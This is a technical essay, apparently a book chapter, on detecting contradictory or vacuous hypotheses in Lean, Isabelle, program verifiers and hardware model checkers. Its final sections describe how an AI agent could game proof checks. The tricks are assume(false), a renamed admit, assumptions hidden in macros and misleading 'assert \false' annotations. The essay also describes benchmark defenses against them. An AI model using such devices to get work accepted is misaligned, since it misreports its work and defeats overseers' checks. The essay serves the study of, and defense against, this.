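A proof of `False` shows that something is wrong with the hypotheses, but it may not be obvious which ones to fix, especially in a theorem with 42 of them. It helps to find a *minimal core*, which is a contradictory set of hypotheses that becomes consistent if any one of them is removed. A simple procedure finds one:

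1. Split every structure and every "and" into separate hypotheses.
2. Discard any hypothesis that the proof of `False` doesn't use.
3. Remove one of the remaining hypotheses and search for `False` again. If the search succeeds, leave that hypothesis out. If it fails, put it back.
4. Repeat step 3 until each hypothesis has had one turn.

Testing each hypothesis once is enough with a perfect prover, because a necessary hypothesis stays necessary after others are removed. A real prover may miss a contradiction and leave an unnecessary hypothesis in the core. To rule this out, the referee can look for an example that satisfies all the others in the core.

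Suppose Variant A also assumed that n is less than 40 and that n is odd. The procedure would then start from all four hypotheses and go as follows.

| Hypothesis removed | Are the others still contradictory? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| n > 2 | No, n = 1 satisfies them | Put it back |
| n² < 2n | No, n = 3 satisfies them | Put it back |
| n < 40 | Yes | Leave it out |
| n is odd | Yes | Leave it out |

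The core is n > 2 and n² < 2n. In the CombiBench problem about repeating words, the core is the lower bound on N and the condition that rules out smaller periods.

A set of hypotheses can have several cores. In Xin and colleagues' example about complex numbers, step 1 gives three claims about every z, and each is false on its own: z² = −1 and z³ = −1 fail at z = 1, and z⁶ = 1 fails at z = 0. Fixing one of them would leave two contradictions, so whoever is repairing the hypotheses has to repeat the search after each fix. Replacing "every z" with a single z that satisfies all three equations wouldn't work either, because z² = −1 implies z⁶ = −1, not 1.

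The core of the Fresnel theorem is `hmono` and `hall`, which contradict each other without the other two hypotheses. For any first-quadrant zero in the sequence, infinitely many mirror images have smaller real parts. By `hall` they all appear in the sequence, and by `hmono` they all come before that zero. This is impossible because only finitely many terms come before any given term.

Changing only `hmono`, so that it orders the zeros by absolute value as the handbook does, would make the statement look closer to the source but leave it vacuous. The zeros x + iy and y + ix have the same absolute value, and `hall` requires both to appear, which is impossible if the absolute values strictly increase. The handbook avoids this problem because it doesn't require its list to contain every zero in the first quadrant. A sound repair has to change `hall` too, for instance by limiting it to zeros whose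 imaginary part is smaller than their real part.

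## Searching for a model of the hypotheses

After someone repairs a theorem like the one about the Fresnel zeros, a referee can search again for a proof of `False`. If the search finds nothing, the referee has learned very little, because `nlinarith` also found nothing in the original version, whose hypotheses were contradictory.

A much better sign is a model of the hypotheses, which is an example in which they are all true. For Variant C, one line of Lean is enough:

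```
example : ∃ n : ℕ, n < 40 := ⟨0, by norm_num⟩
```

The statement is that some natural number is less than 40, and the proof supplies 0. If a theorem's hypotheses H(x) about its variables x were contradictory in Lean, Lean could prove that H(x) is false for every x. A model gives a proof that H(x) is true for some x, and Lean can't prove both unless its own logic is inconsistent. The model therefore shows that the hypotheses are consistent if Lean is, which anyone who relies on Lean already assumes.

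The form of a model depends on the theorem. For a theorem about an arbitrary group, a model is a particular group that meets all the other hypotheses. Variant B's hypothesis is a claim about every natural number, with no variables to choose, so supplying a model would mean proving the claim. For a repaired Fresnel theorem, the model would be the sequence of zeros, and someone would have to prove in Lean that there are infinitely many of them. Supplying a model can therefore take a lot of work, even when nobody doubts that one exists.

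Most tools for finding a model of the hypotheses were built to find counterexamples to theorems. An accepted theorem has no counterexamples, even if it is vacuous, so the referee should first replace its conclusion with `False`. Any case in which the hypotheses hold is a counterexample to the altered theorem, so the tools can search for one.

### Trying particular values

Lean's testing tool is Plausible, formerly called SlimCheck. A referee can run it on Variant C like this:

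```
example (n : ℕ) (h : n < 40) : False := by plausible
```

Plausible picks values for n, discards those that violate the hypothesis, and tests the conclusion on the rest. Here it stops with an error and reports a counterexample, such as n = 0. That value is a model of the hypothesis, so the hypothesis is satisfiable. On Variant A, Plausible discards every value it picks and gives up, which doesn't prove that the hypotheses conflict. It can't test Variant B because it would have to check infinitely many values of m.

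The forum thread *Model finding/Automatic counter example generation in Lean* (Bayer, 2024) describes a limit of this approach. SlimCheck could handle only decidable conditions, those for which Lean has a procedure that returns yes or no. Eric Wieser pointed out that this excludes conditions that a routine such as `norm_num` could prove but that Lean can't simply evaluate. Most statements about real numbers are excluded for the same reason.

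Random values also work badly when few of them satisfy the hypotheses. Suppose a theorem assumes that a is less than b and that a² + b² = c². If a tool picks all three numbers at random from 1 to 100, only 52 of the million combinations satisfy both hypotheses, so it needs about 19,000 attempts on average. A tool that tries small values first needs at most 125, because 3, 4, 5 is one of the 125 combinations of values from 1 to 5.

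A third method, narrowing, leaves parts of the input unspecified until a condition depends on them. If a = 5 and b = 3 already violate the first condition, it tries no values of c. Isabelle's Quickcheck combines random testing, exhaustive testing of small values and narrowing (Cruanes and Blanchette, 2016, *Extending Nunchaku to Dependent Type Theory*). QuickChick, a similar tool for Rocq, can also generate only inputs that satisfy a given condition, such as search trees whose entries are in order.

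Language models can suggest candidates too. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) describes a system in which one language model proposes a counterexample and a second writes a Lean proof that it works. This approach suits the search for a model of the hypotheses well, because the kernel checks the proposed example regardless of how the language model found it.

### Encoding two hypotheses by hand

A finite model finder doesn't start from particular values. It fixes the number of objects and treats every relation between them as unknown. Take these two hypotheses:

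1. Nothing is greater than itself.
2. For each thing, there is something greater.

Suppose there are just two objects, a and b. Write ab for "b is greater than a", and similarly for aa, ba and bb. These are four unknowns, each either true or false, and the hypotheses become conditions on them:

| Hypothesis | Condition for a | Condition for b |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is greater than itself | not aa | not bb |
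| Something is greater than each thing | aa or ab | ba or bb |

A program called a satisfiability solver, or SAT solver, looks for a way to make all the conditions true. Here there is only one way. Since aa is false, ab must be true, and since bb is false, ba must be true. In the resulting model each object is greater than the other, which satisfies both hypotheses even though it doesn't fit the usual meaning of "greater". With only one object there would be no model, because the conditions would be "not aa" and "aa". A finder therefore fails at size one and moves on to size two.

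The referee doesn't have to trust the finder, because Lean can check the answer. `Bool` is Lean's type with two elements, and "different from" is the relation the solver found:

```
example : ∃ R : Bool → Bool → Prop,
    (∀ x, ¬ R x x) ∧ (∀ x, ∃ y, R x y) :=
  ⟨fun x y => x ≠ y, by decide⟩
```

We now add a third hypothesis, that if y is greater than x and z is greater than y, then z is greater than x. With two objects this produces eight conditions, one of which is "if ab and ba, then aa". The solver already had to make ab and ba true and aa false, so there is no model of size two.

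No finite model satisfies all three hypotheses. If you start with any object in a finite model and keep moving to a greater one, you eventually return to an object you have already visited, and by the third hypothesis that object is greater than itself. The hypotheses are still consistent, because the natural numbers with their usual order satisfy them, but a finder that tries only finite sizes would never find this model.

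### Nitpick, Nunchaku and Lean

Nitpick, the best-known model finder for Isabelle, automates this encoding. It passes the problem to Kodkod, a finder built on a SAT solver. *Nitpick* (2013) explains that the tool approximates infinite types by finite subsets. By default, it tries up to ten objects of each unspecified type.

An example in Isabelle's user guide for Nitpick shows why the size matters. It uses the false claim that if a set A has a member, then "the member of A" belongs to A. The claim is true if A has exactly one member. If A has two, the phrase doesn't identify a single object, and Isabelle's operator for "the" may return any object. A counterexample therefore needs two objects in A and a third outside it for the operator to return, and Nitpick finds one at size three.

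The search space grows quickly with the number of objects. One binary relation on ten objects gives 100 unknowns and 2¹⁰⁰ possible assignments. Solvers skip nearly all of these by working out which values are forced, as in the two-object example, but finite model finders still tend to struggle beyond about 20 objects.

Nunchaku is a successor to Nitpick that also works outside Isabelle. Instead of encoding the problem again for each size, it translates the whole problem once for a more general solver. Cruanes and Blanchette use the example of finding a natural number m that is even and not zero, where "even" and "odd" are defined in terms of each other. In outline, Nunchaku does the following:

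1. It removes unused definitions and replaces general types with specific ones.
2. It turns the definitions of "even" and "odd" into recursive functions.
3. It restricts each function to an unspecified finite set of inputs, and adds a condition that the answer may depend only on inputs in that set.
4. It passes the result to the solver CVC4.
5. It translates the solver's answer back. The answer is m = 2, with "even" true at 0 and 2 and left unspecified elsewhere.

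Step 3 lets a finite search handle functions with infinitely many possible inputs. For example, to find an m whose factorial exceeds 100, the solver needs only the factorials of 0 to 5.

This works because a definition fixes the function's other values. A hypothesis about infinitely many objects, however, could fail for one the solver never checked. Cruanes and Blanchette call the situation "hopeless for arbitrary axioms or hypotheses". This seriously limits the method's use for detecting vacuous theorems, because laundered hypotheses are often general lemmas that begin "for every".

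Assumptions inside type classes are easier to handle. Cruanes and Blanchette propose keeping a class's data, deleting the proofs that come with it, and adding its laws to the problem as ordinary conditions. A model must then satisfy those laws too, so an author couldn't hide an assumption from the search by moving it into a class.

Lean has had less support for model finding than Isabelle. In *Research Internship Report*, Le Hénaff (2018) connected Nunchaku to an earlier version of Lean, but Lean developers in Bayer's 2024 thread knew of no tool like Nitpick for the current version. Jannis Limperg said this was because building one takes a lot of work and brings little academic reward. Chako, a separate tool, now finds finite models for Lean.

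More than one method is worth trying. Cruanes and Blanchette report that Nitpick did very well on a specification of how C++ programs share memory, where the difficulty was the number of combinations. For a formalization of a Java-like language, writing executable definitions and testing them with Quickcheck made more sense.

### Gödel's ontological argument

Researchers have used model finders and provers to settle one well-known question about consistency. In 1970 the logician Kurt Gödel wrote a proof that God necessarily exists, using modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. He showed some notes on it to Dana Scott, who presented a slightly different version at a Princeton seminar. Gödel's manuscript turned up later among his papers.

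Gödel calls a being God-like if it has every "positive" property. He doesn't define "positive", but his assumptions and definitions include these:

- Exactly one of each property and its negation is positive.
- If a positive property necessarily implies another property, the second is positive too.
- A property is an *essence* of a thing if it necessarily implies every property that the thing has.
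- A thing has *necessary existence* if, for each of its essences, there is necessarily something with that essence.
- Necessary existence is a positive property.

Scott's definition of essence adds a condition to Gödel's, that the thing must itself have the property. In *Automating Gödel's Ontological Proof of God's Existence with Higher-order Automated Theorem Provers*, Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo gave Scott's version to Nitpick, which found a model in about seven seconds. When they used Gödel's definition instead, the automated prover LEO-II derived a contradiction in under eight seconds. Their later paper, *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument*, dates the discovery to 2013. Philosophers had been discussing the argument since the 1970s without noticing the contradiction.

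Understanding LEO-II's output took the researchers a long time. Benzmüller and Scott (2025), in *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument*, give a readable version, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Consider a property that nothing can have, such as being different from oneself. Call it the empty property. Since nothing can have it, it necessarily implies every property.
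2. By Gödel's definition, the empty property is therefore an essence of everything.
3. For a thing to have necessary existence, something would have to have the empty property. So nothing can have necessary existence.
4. Necessary existence is then another property that nothing can have, so it too implies every property, including the empty one. Since necessary existence is positive, the empty property is positive.
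5. The empty property also implies its own negation, so the negation is positive as well. But only one of the two can be positive.

Scott's condition blocks step 2, because nothing has the empty property. Scott added it because it seemed natural, without knowing that it avoided a contradiction. The condition appears in some of Gödel's earlier notes, and nobody knows whether he left it out of the 1970 manuscript on purpose.

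The experiment also shows that a failed search is weak evidence. LEO-II found the contradiction in seconds when the researchers gave it only five of the eight axioms and definitions. With all eight, it ran out of time, and so did Nitpick and another prover, Satallax. A referee who had tried only the full list would have found neither a contradiction nor a model.

Nitpick's model of Scott's version is small enough to check by hand. It has one possible world and one being, so there are only two properties. The being has one, which is positive, and lacks the other, which is not. The being is God-like because it has the only positive property. That property is also its essence, and since something has it in the only possible world, the being has necessary existence.

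Nitpick also helped test whether an assumption was necessary. The proof of Scott's final theorem needs the relation "is possible from" to be symmetric, meaning that if one world is possible from another, the second is possible from the first. When Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo dropped this assumption, Nitpick found a countermodel to the theorem within seconds. This is much stronger evidence that the theorem needs the assumption than a prover's failure to find a proof without it.

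*Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (Benzmüller, 2026) moves this work from Isabelle to Lean. Lean's core has no model finder, so the Lean files record Nitpick's 65 results as comments, which Lean doesn't check. Lean could check a small countermodel entered by hand, but these files declare the worlds, the beings and the relation between worlds as global axioms, and nobody can substitute particular values for an axiom. For two results, Benzmüller shows how to write these axioms as parameters and hypotheses instead, which would allow the substitution. Authors who want others to be able to test their assumptions should do the same.

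### Probability assumptions as polynomials

For some kinds of assumption, a program can always decide whether a model exists, given enough time. The inconsistent probability assumptions that Gandolfi tried on GPT-o1 are of this kind. His procedure turns them into polynomial equations and inequalities. For assumptions about two events A and B, one can do this as follows:

1. List the possible combinations, which are A only, B only, both and neither, and give each an unknown probability.
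2. Require that each unknown is at least 0 and that they add up to 1.
3. Rewrite every assumption in terms of the unknowns.
4. Ask whether any real numbers satisfy all the resulting conditions.

The solutions of such a system form what mathematicians call a semi-algebraic set. The assumptions are consistent exactly when this set is not empty.

In the earlier example, A has probability 0.7, B has probability 0.6, and they never happen together. "A only" is then 0.7 and "B only" is 0.6, which leaves −0.3 for "neither". That breaks the rule in step 2, so there is no model. If the third assumption is instead that A and B are independent, the probability of "both" is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, which gives 0.28 for "A only", 0.18 for "B only" and 0.12 for "neither". These four numbers are a model.

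Independence hypotheses lead to polynomial equations because they multiply unknown probabilities together. Suppose that two independent events each have probability x, and that exactly one of them happens with probability 0.6. These hypotheses can't all be true, because they require 2x(1 − x) = 0.6, and the left side is never more than 0.5.

Gandolfi's program detects contradictions like this with cylindrical decomposition, which divides the space of possible values into finitely many regions where no polynomial changes sign and tests one point from each. In the last example, 2x(1 − x) − 0.6 has no real roots, so it has the same sign everywhere. Testing x = 0.5 gives −0.1, so the expression is always negative. If the required probability were 0.42 instead of 0.6, the roots 0.3 and 0.7 would each give a model.

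Gandolfi ran the procedure in Mathematica. It found the contradictions in his first five examples in 0.9 to 43.6 milliseconds each. On the sixth, which has five events or variables, it had no answer after what appears to be more than a million milliseconds, or about 17 minutes. Assumptions about n events can involve up to 2ⁿ unknowns, so the work can grow very fast. The way a problem is set up can affect the running time more than how difficult the problem looks. When Gandolfi rewrote the sixth example with fewer variables, the procedure took 1.2 milliseconds.

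Gandolfi (2015), in *Probability and Hilbert's VI problem*, shows that probability assumptions about finitely many repeatable events are inconsistent exactly when someone can make a guaranteed profit by betting against a person who believes them. Someone who believes the first example should be willing to pay 0.70 for a ticket worth 1 if A happens, and 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if B happens. The seller collects 1.30 and never pays out more than 1, because A and B can't both happen. The equivalence doesn't hold for continuous variables, where assumptions may have no model even though no bet against them guarantees a profit.

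### Requiring authors to supply an example

Searching for a model is harder for a referee than for the author, who should know what the theorem is about. A project can therefore require every author to supply one. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* does this for its one outside assumption, a type class called `TrustedOracle`, which assumes that a certain kind of attestation truthfully reflects a player's intent. The project supplies an example that satisfies the assumption, to show that it can hold, and one that doesn't, to show that it isn't trivially true.

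Some systems build in this requirement. In the theorem prover ACL2, a user can introduce a function known only by its properties with the command `encapsulate`, for example that f(n) is always greater than n. ACL2 accepts the property only after the user defines a function that has it, such as n + 1. It then hides that definition, so later proofs can use only the stated property. Lean's `opaque` command can do much the same if the user builds the property into the function's type.

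Isabelle is less strict. Its locales are named bundles of symbols and assumptions, much like structures in Lean. To apply a locale's theorems to particular objects, a user must give an *interpretation*, which includes a proof that they satisfy the assumptions. But Isabelle accepts a locale that has no interpretation, even if its assumptions contradict each other, so a project has to make its own rule that every locale needs one.

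An example for each structure or locale isn't enough if the theorem adds hypotheses of its own. As Variant A shows, hypotheses that can each be satisfied may still contradict each other. The most reliable requirement is that the author apply the final theorem to a particular case:

```
example : Nat.Prime (7^2 + 7 + 41) := variant_C 7 (by norm_num)
```

Lean accepts this line only because `norm_num` proves the hypothesis that 7 is less than 40. No such line is possible for Variant A, whatever number is used. Adding such a line gives the last theorem in a project the same protection that earlier theorems get when later proofs use them.

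### Trivial examples

An author or a model finder can show that the hypotheses have a model by giving one that is too simple to be of interest. Model finders are especially likely to do this because they try the smallest sizes first. Suppose a theorem about a commutative ring, which is a system of numbers that one can add, subtract and multiply, assumes that 2 = 0 and 3 = 0. Each assumption is true in some useful rings, but together they imply that 1 = 3 − 2 = 0, and so every x equals x · 1 = x · 0 = 0. The hypotheses have a model, but the theorem applies only to the ring whose single element is 0.

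An empty model can be even less informative. Benzmüller points out that Gödel's inconsistent axioms become consistent if there are no possible worlds, because each axiom is a claim about every world. In Isabelle, every type is assumed to have at least one element, so the problem doesn't come up. Lean allows empty types, so the Lean version of the argument needs an explicit assumption that some world exists.

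It therefore helps to look at the model, not just check that one exists. Benzmüller and Scott also tried another repair of Gödel's argument, changing what it means for one property to imply another. Nitpick found two models of the main assumptions. One was the model it had found for Scott's version. In the other, the only being does not exist in the only world and isn't God-like, and the empty property is positive. Gödel plainly didn't have this second model in mind, and a further axiom, based on one of his footnotes, rules it out.

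A referee can exclude the trivial case with an extra hypothesis, as with the increasing list that had to end where it began. For the ring, the hypothesis is that 0 and 1 are different. For Scott's axioms, it could be that something is true but not necessarily true. No model satisfies this, because the axioms imply that every truth is necessary. One can't tell this from Nitpick's model, which has only one world, so every truth in it is automatically necessary. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo call this consequence of the axioms probably the most fundamental criticism of Gödel's argument, though Benzmüller and Scott think that Gödel presumably wanted it.

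The best example is usually one that the person who requested the theorem cares about. In Ilin's plasma project, the proof that the bundled conditions hold in the physical case was far more useful than an artificial example would have been. But no example can show that a theorem is general enough. Variant C, for example, holds for 7 and for 39 other numbers but is still too narrow.

### When no search can succeed

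No tool can decide in every case whether a set of hypotheses is consistent. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can do this even for first-order logic, which allows "for every object" and "there is an object" but not "for every property", and so is weaker than the logic of Lean or Isabelle.

Running two searches side by side comes close to such an algorithm. One lists all possible proofs and will eventually find a contradiction if there is one. The other tries larger and larger finite models of the hypotheses and will eventually find one if there is one. If the hypotheses are consistent but have only infinite models, like the three about "greater", both searches run forever, and the user can't tell whether an answer is about to appear.

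Other methods fill part of the gap. Some first-order provers can establish consistency without a model by showing that they have derived everything that could matter and found no contradiction. *Trace-Tree Magmas* (2026) describes a program that automatically builds infinite models for one kind of problem, in which a set with a single operation must satisfy one equation and violate another. The program checks its candidates as it goes, but a model counts only if Lean accepts the final proof. Church and Turing's result implies that no collection of such methods can cover every case.

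A further difficulty is that Lean can neither prove nor refute some hypotheses. The standard example is the continuum hypothesis, which says that no set is larger than the natural numbers but smaller than the real numbers. If Lean is consistent, nobody will ever derive `False` from this hypothesis alone in Lean, and nobody will ever prove it there either. Logicians still know that it is consistent with the standard axioms of set theory, if those axioms are themselves consistent, because Gödel built a model of set theory in which it is true. Open conjectures usually have no such result. If nobody has found either a contradiction or a model, we don't know whether the conjecture is consistent.

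Even a successful search proves only relative consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says that a consistent theory strong enough for basic arithmetic, whose axioms a program can list, can't prove its own consistency. A model built in Lean therefore can't rule out a contradiction in Lean's logic, and Gandolfi's 2015 paper accepts the same limit for probability theory. The theorem also limits what a verified kernel such as con-leche can offer, because any proof that the whole of Lean's logic is consistent has to assume something that Lean, if it is consistent, can't prove.

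## Checking assumptions in program verifiers and model checkers

Engineers who verify software and hardware met this problem long before language models wrote proofs. A program verifier such as Dafny, Verus or Frama-C checks each function against its contract, which consists of preconditions that must be true when the function starts and postconditions that must be true when it returns. The verifier takes one function at a time, assumes its preconditions and tries to prove its postconditions. At each call to the function, it tries to prove the preconditions and then assumes the postconditions. It usually passes these logical problems to an SMT solver, an automatic prover that extends a SAT solver to arithmetic and data structures.

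### Four ways to assume too much

The bluntest way is an `assume` statement, which tells the verifier to accept a fact without proof. Verus, a verifier for the Rust language, accepts this function:

```
fn square(n: u8) -> (r: u16)
    ensures r == n * n,
{
    assume(false); 7
}
```

If a Verus function begins with `assume(false)`, it can have the postcondition that its result equals n² and still return 7 for every input. Verus reports no errors because anything follows from `false`. Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026) explain in *TLA-Verus* that `assume` statements exist so that programmers can record trusted facts about hardware and libraries outside the verified code.

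The second way is a trusted contract for a function whose code the verifier never sees. This example, in C with Frama-C's annotations, is adapted from Blanchard, Correnson and colleagues (2024), in *No Smoke without Fire*:

```
/*@ assigns \nothing; ensures *p == \old(*p) + 1; */
void incr(int *p);

//@ ensures \result == 42;
int main(void) { int x = 0; incr(&x); return x; }
```

The contract in the first line specifies both that `incr` changes nothing in memory and that it adds 1 to the number at p. Frama-C has no code for `incr` to check against this contract, so it assumes both claims and proves that the program returns 42. The first claim should be `assigns *p`, which means that `incr` may change only that number.

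A precondition that no caller can meet has the same effect, as in this variation on another example from Blanchard and colleagues:

```
/*@ requires n > 10;
    requires n < 5;
    ensures \result == 7; */
int f(int n) { return n; }
```

Frama-C proves every obligation for `f`, even though its precondition requires n to be both above 10 and below 5. Any caller would have to prove that precondition, but nothing calls the outermost function of a program, so a contradictory precondition there can go unnoticed. The same is true of contradictory hypotheses in the last theorem of a Lean project, because no later proof uses it.

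The fourth way is to restrict the environment in which the program runs, which people can do without noticing. Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks*, a manual page for a verifier of smart contracts (programs that hold and move money on a blockchain), gives an example much like this:

```
env e; uint amount; address recipient;
require balanceOf(recipient) == 0 && amount > 0;
deposit(e, amount);
transfer(e, recipient, amount);
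assert balanceOf(recipient) > 0;
```

The variable `e` holds the details of a call, including how much money the caller sends. In this contract, `deposit` always fails if the caller sends no money, and `transfer` always fails if the caller sends any. Because the rule uses the same `e` for both, one of them fails in every case. No run reaches the last line, so the rule passes whatever is on that line. Neither `require` condition is wrong, and a reviewer who read only those would approve them.

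### Requests that never arrive

Hardware designers often use a model checker, a program that explores the states a system can reach and tests whether a property holds in all of them. They write the property in temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" (G) and "eventually" (F) to ordinary logic. The standard example is that every request is eventually granted:

G(request → F grant)

A system that never sends a request satisfies this formula. If someone has accidentally disconnected the request wire, the model checker will report a pass, and the designer won't learn whether the system grants requests.

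In the late 1990s Ilan Beer, Shoham Ben-David and colleagues at IBM wrote that typically about 20% of formulas passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. They added that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. The figure comes from their experience, not a controlled count, but it suggests that vacuous passes were common among careful people who weren't trying to cheat.

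Beer and colleagues' method of detecting vacuity worked for a restricted class of formulas. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi then gave a more general definition, which *LASA* (Ankireddy, Paria and colleagues, 2025) restates. Under this definition, a system M satisfies a formula φ vacuously if M satisfies φ and some part ψ of φ does not affect φ in M, meaning that M would still satisfy the formula whatever formula replaced ψ.

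Nobody can try every replacement, but if ψ occurs only once in the formula, it is enough to try "true" and "false". Making "grant" true more often can never make the example formula fail, so if the formula passes with "false" in place of "grant", it passes with any replacement. For "request", which is on the other side of the arrow, the replacement to test is "true".

| Replacement | What the new formula means | What a pass shows |
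|---|---|---|
| "grant" becomes "false" | Nobody ever sends a request | The original pass says nothing about grants |
| "request" becomes "true" | Grants keep coming, whether or not anyone asks | Requests make no difference to the result |

The first result is nearly always a problem. The second may be harmless, since a scheduler that serves each device in rotation would produce it. *Vacuity in practice*, a later paper by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, some from the same circle, notes that engineers do not regard every vacuity found in real projects as a problem. IBM's "always" was therefore too strong, at least for the later, broader definitions of vacuity.

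The shortcut can give the wrong answer if ψ occurs more than once. Suppose a system has a light that stays on and a clock that ticks, and the formula is "the light is always on, or the light is always off". The formula still passes if "the light is on" is replaced in both places by "true", or in both places by "false". But it fails if the replacement is "the clock shows an even number", so the light does matter. For CTL, a common temporal logic, deciding whether ψ matters is co-NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case.

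When a replacement fails, the model checker returns a counterexample. A counterexample to "nobody ever sends a request" is a run in which somebody does, and if the original property has passed, that request receives its grant. Model-checking researchers call such a run an interesting witness. Like a model of a theorem's hypotheses, it shows that the precondition can be met, and a designer can inspect it to judge whether the case is realistic.

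Ankireddy and colleagues say that existing methods for generating hardware properties with language models often produce vacuous ones. Their system uses Kupferman and Vardi's results to discard the vacuous properties before testing a chip design.

### Smoke tests and contradiction warnings

Program verifiers look for contradictions using methods that resemble the search for `False` and the goal-independence test in Lean. The first method is the smoke test, in which the verifier inserts an assertion of `false` at some point in the program and tries to prove it. If it succeeds, no valid run can reach that point.

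Frama-C does this with the option `-wp-smoke-tests`. On the function `f`, it reports a failed smoke test for the preconditions. On the program that calls `incr`, it reports one failure at the call and another at the code after it. It also catches a precondition that contradicts an axiom elsewhere in the file, which a reader of the function can easily miss.

Testing every line would take too long and produce repetitive warnings, because every line after an unreachable one in a straight sequence is also unreachable. According to Frama-C's *WpReached*, the tool tests only assignments, returns and function calls, and skips those that an earlier test already covers. Blanchard and colleagues compare the method to ordinary software testing. The method finds a contradiction only at the points it tests, and only if the solver proves `false` there.

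Smoke tests also flag code that is unreachable on purpose. A division function may have the precondition b > 0 and still contain a branch for b = 0, in case unverified code calls it. The author can silence the warning by writing `assert \false` in that branch, which Frama-C must then prove. This is reasonable for defensive code, but an agent could use the same assertion to label an accidental contradiction as intentional, so a referee should read every such annotation.

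Dafny gets similar information from the proof itself. To prove a goal, it uses a solver to check whether all the assumptions could be true while the goal is false. If this is impossible, the solver can also list the statements it used to show this, called an unsatisfiable core. If the goal is not in the core, the assumptions alone are contradictory, and Dafny warns that it "proved using contradictory assumptions".

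Tomb and Joshi (2025), in *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, give an example of a trusted contract that is contradictory only for some calls. The contract says that a function searching part of a list returns a result strictly between the positions `beg` and `end`. This is possible if the positions are 0 and 5, but the program calls the function with 0 and 1, which have no whole number between them. Dafny then proves the false assertion that some entry of the list [42, 43] equals 45. It warns of the contradiction at that assertion because it analyses the assumptions in force at each goal.

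Dafny's warning is also harder to evade than the goal-independence test in Lean, which a proof can pass by hiding a contradiction in an intermediate step. Dafny treats each intermediate assertion as a goal, so it should warn separately about any that is proved from a contradiction. It can still miss a contradiction, because the core can include statements the solver didn't need, and no warning appears if the goal is one of them (Dafny, 2023).

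Tomb and Joshi ran the analysis on four large Dafny projects, three of them public, and got 707 warnings. They classified 705 of them:

| Cause | Warnings |
|---|---|
| Unnecessary precondition or assumption | 270 |
| Unnecessary intermediate assertion | 267 |
| Contradiction in Dafny's own background axioms | 69 |
| Proof or specification code for impossible cases | 40 |
| Intentional proof by contradiction | 31 |
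| `assume false` written by the author | 17 |
| Run-time test of something already proved | 9 |
| Unreachable program code | 2 |

Most of the warnings concern clutter. The most serious finding was in the third row, where all 69 warnings came from one project. The analysis was meant to find errors in users' specifications, but these warnings revealed a mistake in the axioms that Dafny itself supplies about newly created objects. The developers have since fixed it.

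Smoke testing produced 2,897 warnings and Dafny's analysis produced 78 on the one project where Tomb and Joshi could compare the two methods. Smoke testing also took about 30% longer. They used the smoke tests in Boogie, the simpler language into which Dafny translates programs, so many of the warnings probably concerned code that no programmer had written. Frama-C's more selective tests might do better. Dafny's analysis added between 20% and 73% to the total verification time of the four projects and caused a few proofs that had passed to fail.

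Certora checks for vacuity only if the user asks for it, according to its manual. The basic setting tests whether any run can reach the end of a rule, and flags the example with `deposit` and `transfer`. The advanced setting also examines the parts of each assertion, much as Kupferman and Vardi's method does. It flags "if x < 0 then x ≥ 5" when x is an unsigned number, because x is never negative. The manual recommends starting with the basic setting because the advanced one flags some correct rules.

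### Two benchmarks for AI agents

An AI agent that writes verified software could use any of these devices to get a proof accepted. Strelbytska and colleagues address this in TLA-Verus, a benchmark made from 16,459 pairs, each containing a system description and a property. The descriptions come from public code repositories and are written in TLA+, a language that companies such as Amazon use to design distributed systems. The researchers translated them into Verus and asked agents to prove the properties.

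Each submission must pass two checks. The first confirms that the original task's contracts, definitions and executable code are unchanged, except that the agent may add to them. The second searches the proof for any new statement that Verus would accept without proof, such as `assume`, `admit`, an axiom, or a function marked `external_body`, whose contract Verus trusts. It must also detect disguised forms of these, because an agent could import `admit` under the name `shh` or put `assume(false)` inside a macro. The two checks complement each other, as statement matching and axiom lists do in Lean.

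The agent also has no control over the checks. It has its own account on the computer, and so do the second language model that reviews its work and the program that runs the checks. Only that program can add a proof to the main version of the project.

Before any agent attempted the tasks, the researchers dropped those that Verus accepted with an empty proof, since these were trivial or vacuous. This removed 145 of the 6,070 translations made by a conventional program (2.4%) and 1,235 of the 13,608 that a language model had translated and judged provable (9.1%). The two methods succeeded on different tasks, so the difference in rates doesn't show that the language model was worse. Both rates also include tasks that were merely easy as well as vacuous ones.

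An empty proof can't reveal a contradiction that takes work to find. One public description of a Raft-style voting protocol came with the property that two computers are never leaders in the same term. The proving agent claimed this was false and gave a ten-step run with two leaders. The reviewing agent traced the run and found that its first step was impossible, because the description required the set of messages to equal two different sets at once. The proving agent then proved the property by showing that no computer in a cluster of two or more ever becomes a candidate, let alone a leader.

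That proof would pass both of the benchmark's checks, since the agent didn't change or fake anything. Kupferman and Vardi's method would have exposed the problem. Replacing "they are the same computer" with "false" turns the property into the claim that there is never a leader, which also passes. Asking for a run in which someone wins an election would also have exposed it.

Strelbytska and colleagues took more care with the 40 tasks they used to compare models. They checked that each translation had the same assumptions as the original description, with no invented preconditions. They also checked that each translation stated the same property, and found one pair of translations that made opposite claims.

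In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) apply verification to 500 real bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. They can't verify a whole repository, so they model only the functions that the fix changes and use axioms to describe the existing functions it calls. They guarantee that if a verified implementation meets the specification, the equivalent Python patch fixes the bug. They say this relies on trusting that the axioms are true of the real functions and that the verified code behaves like the Python code.

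Ma and colleagues test both the axioms and the verified code by running the real software. Language models look for inputs that violate an axiom, and a single violation is enough to reject it. A program compares the verified code's results with those of the repaired Python function on at least 100,000 generated inputs. Under two of the three verifiers, an agent must first translate the verified code into Python, a step they call the weakest link. These tests don't prove that an axiom is true, but they are far better evidence than an agent's assurance.

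Axioms were often avoidable. The three verifiers needed very different numbers of them for the same 500 bugs: 264 in Nagini, which checks Python, 80 in Velvet, which is built on Lean, and only 3 in Lean itself. In Lean, one can often prove the theorem for every possible behavior of an existing function, so nothing about the function has to be assumed. In Velvet, the function's result is often taken as an input instead. This also avoids an axiom, but the resulting statement is weaker because it doesn't specify how the function produces that result.

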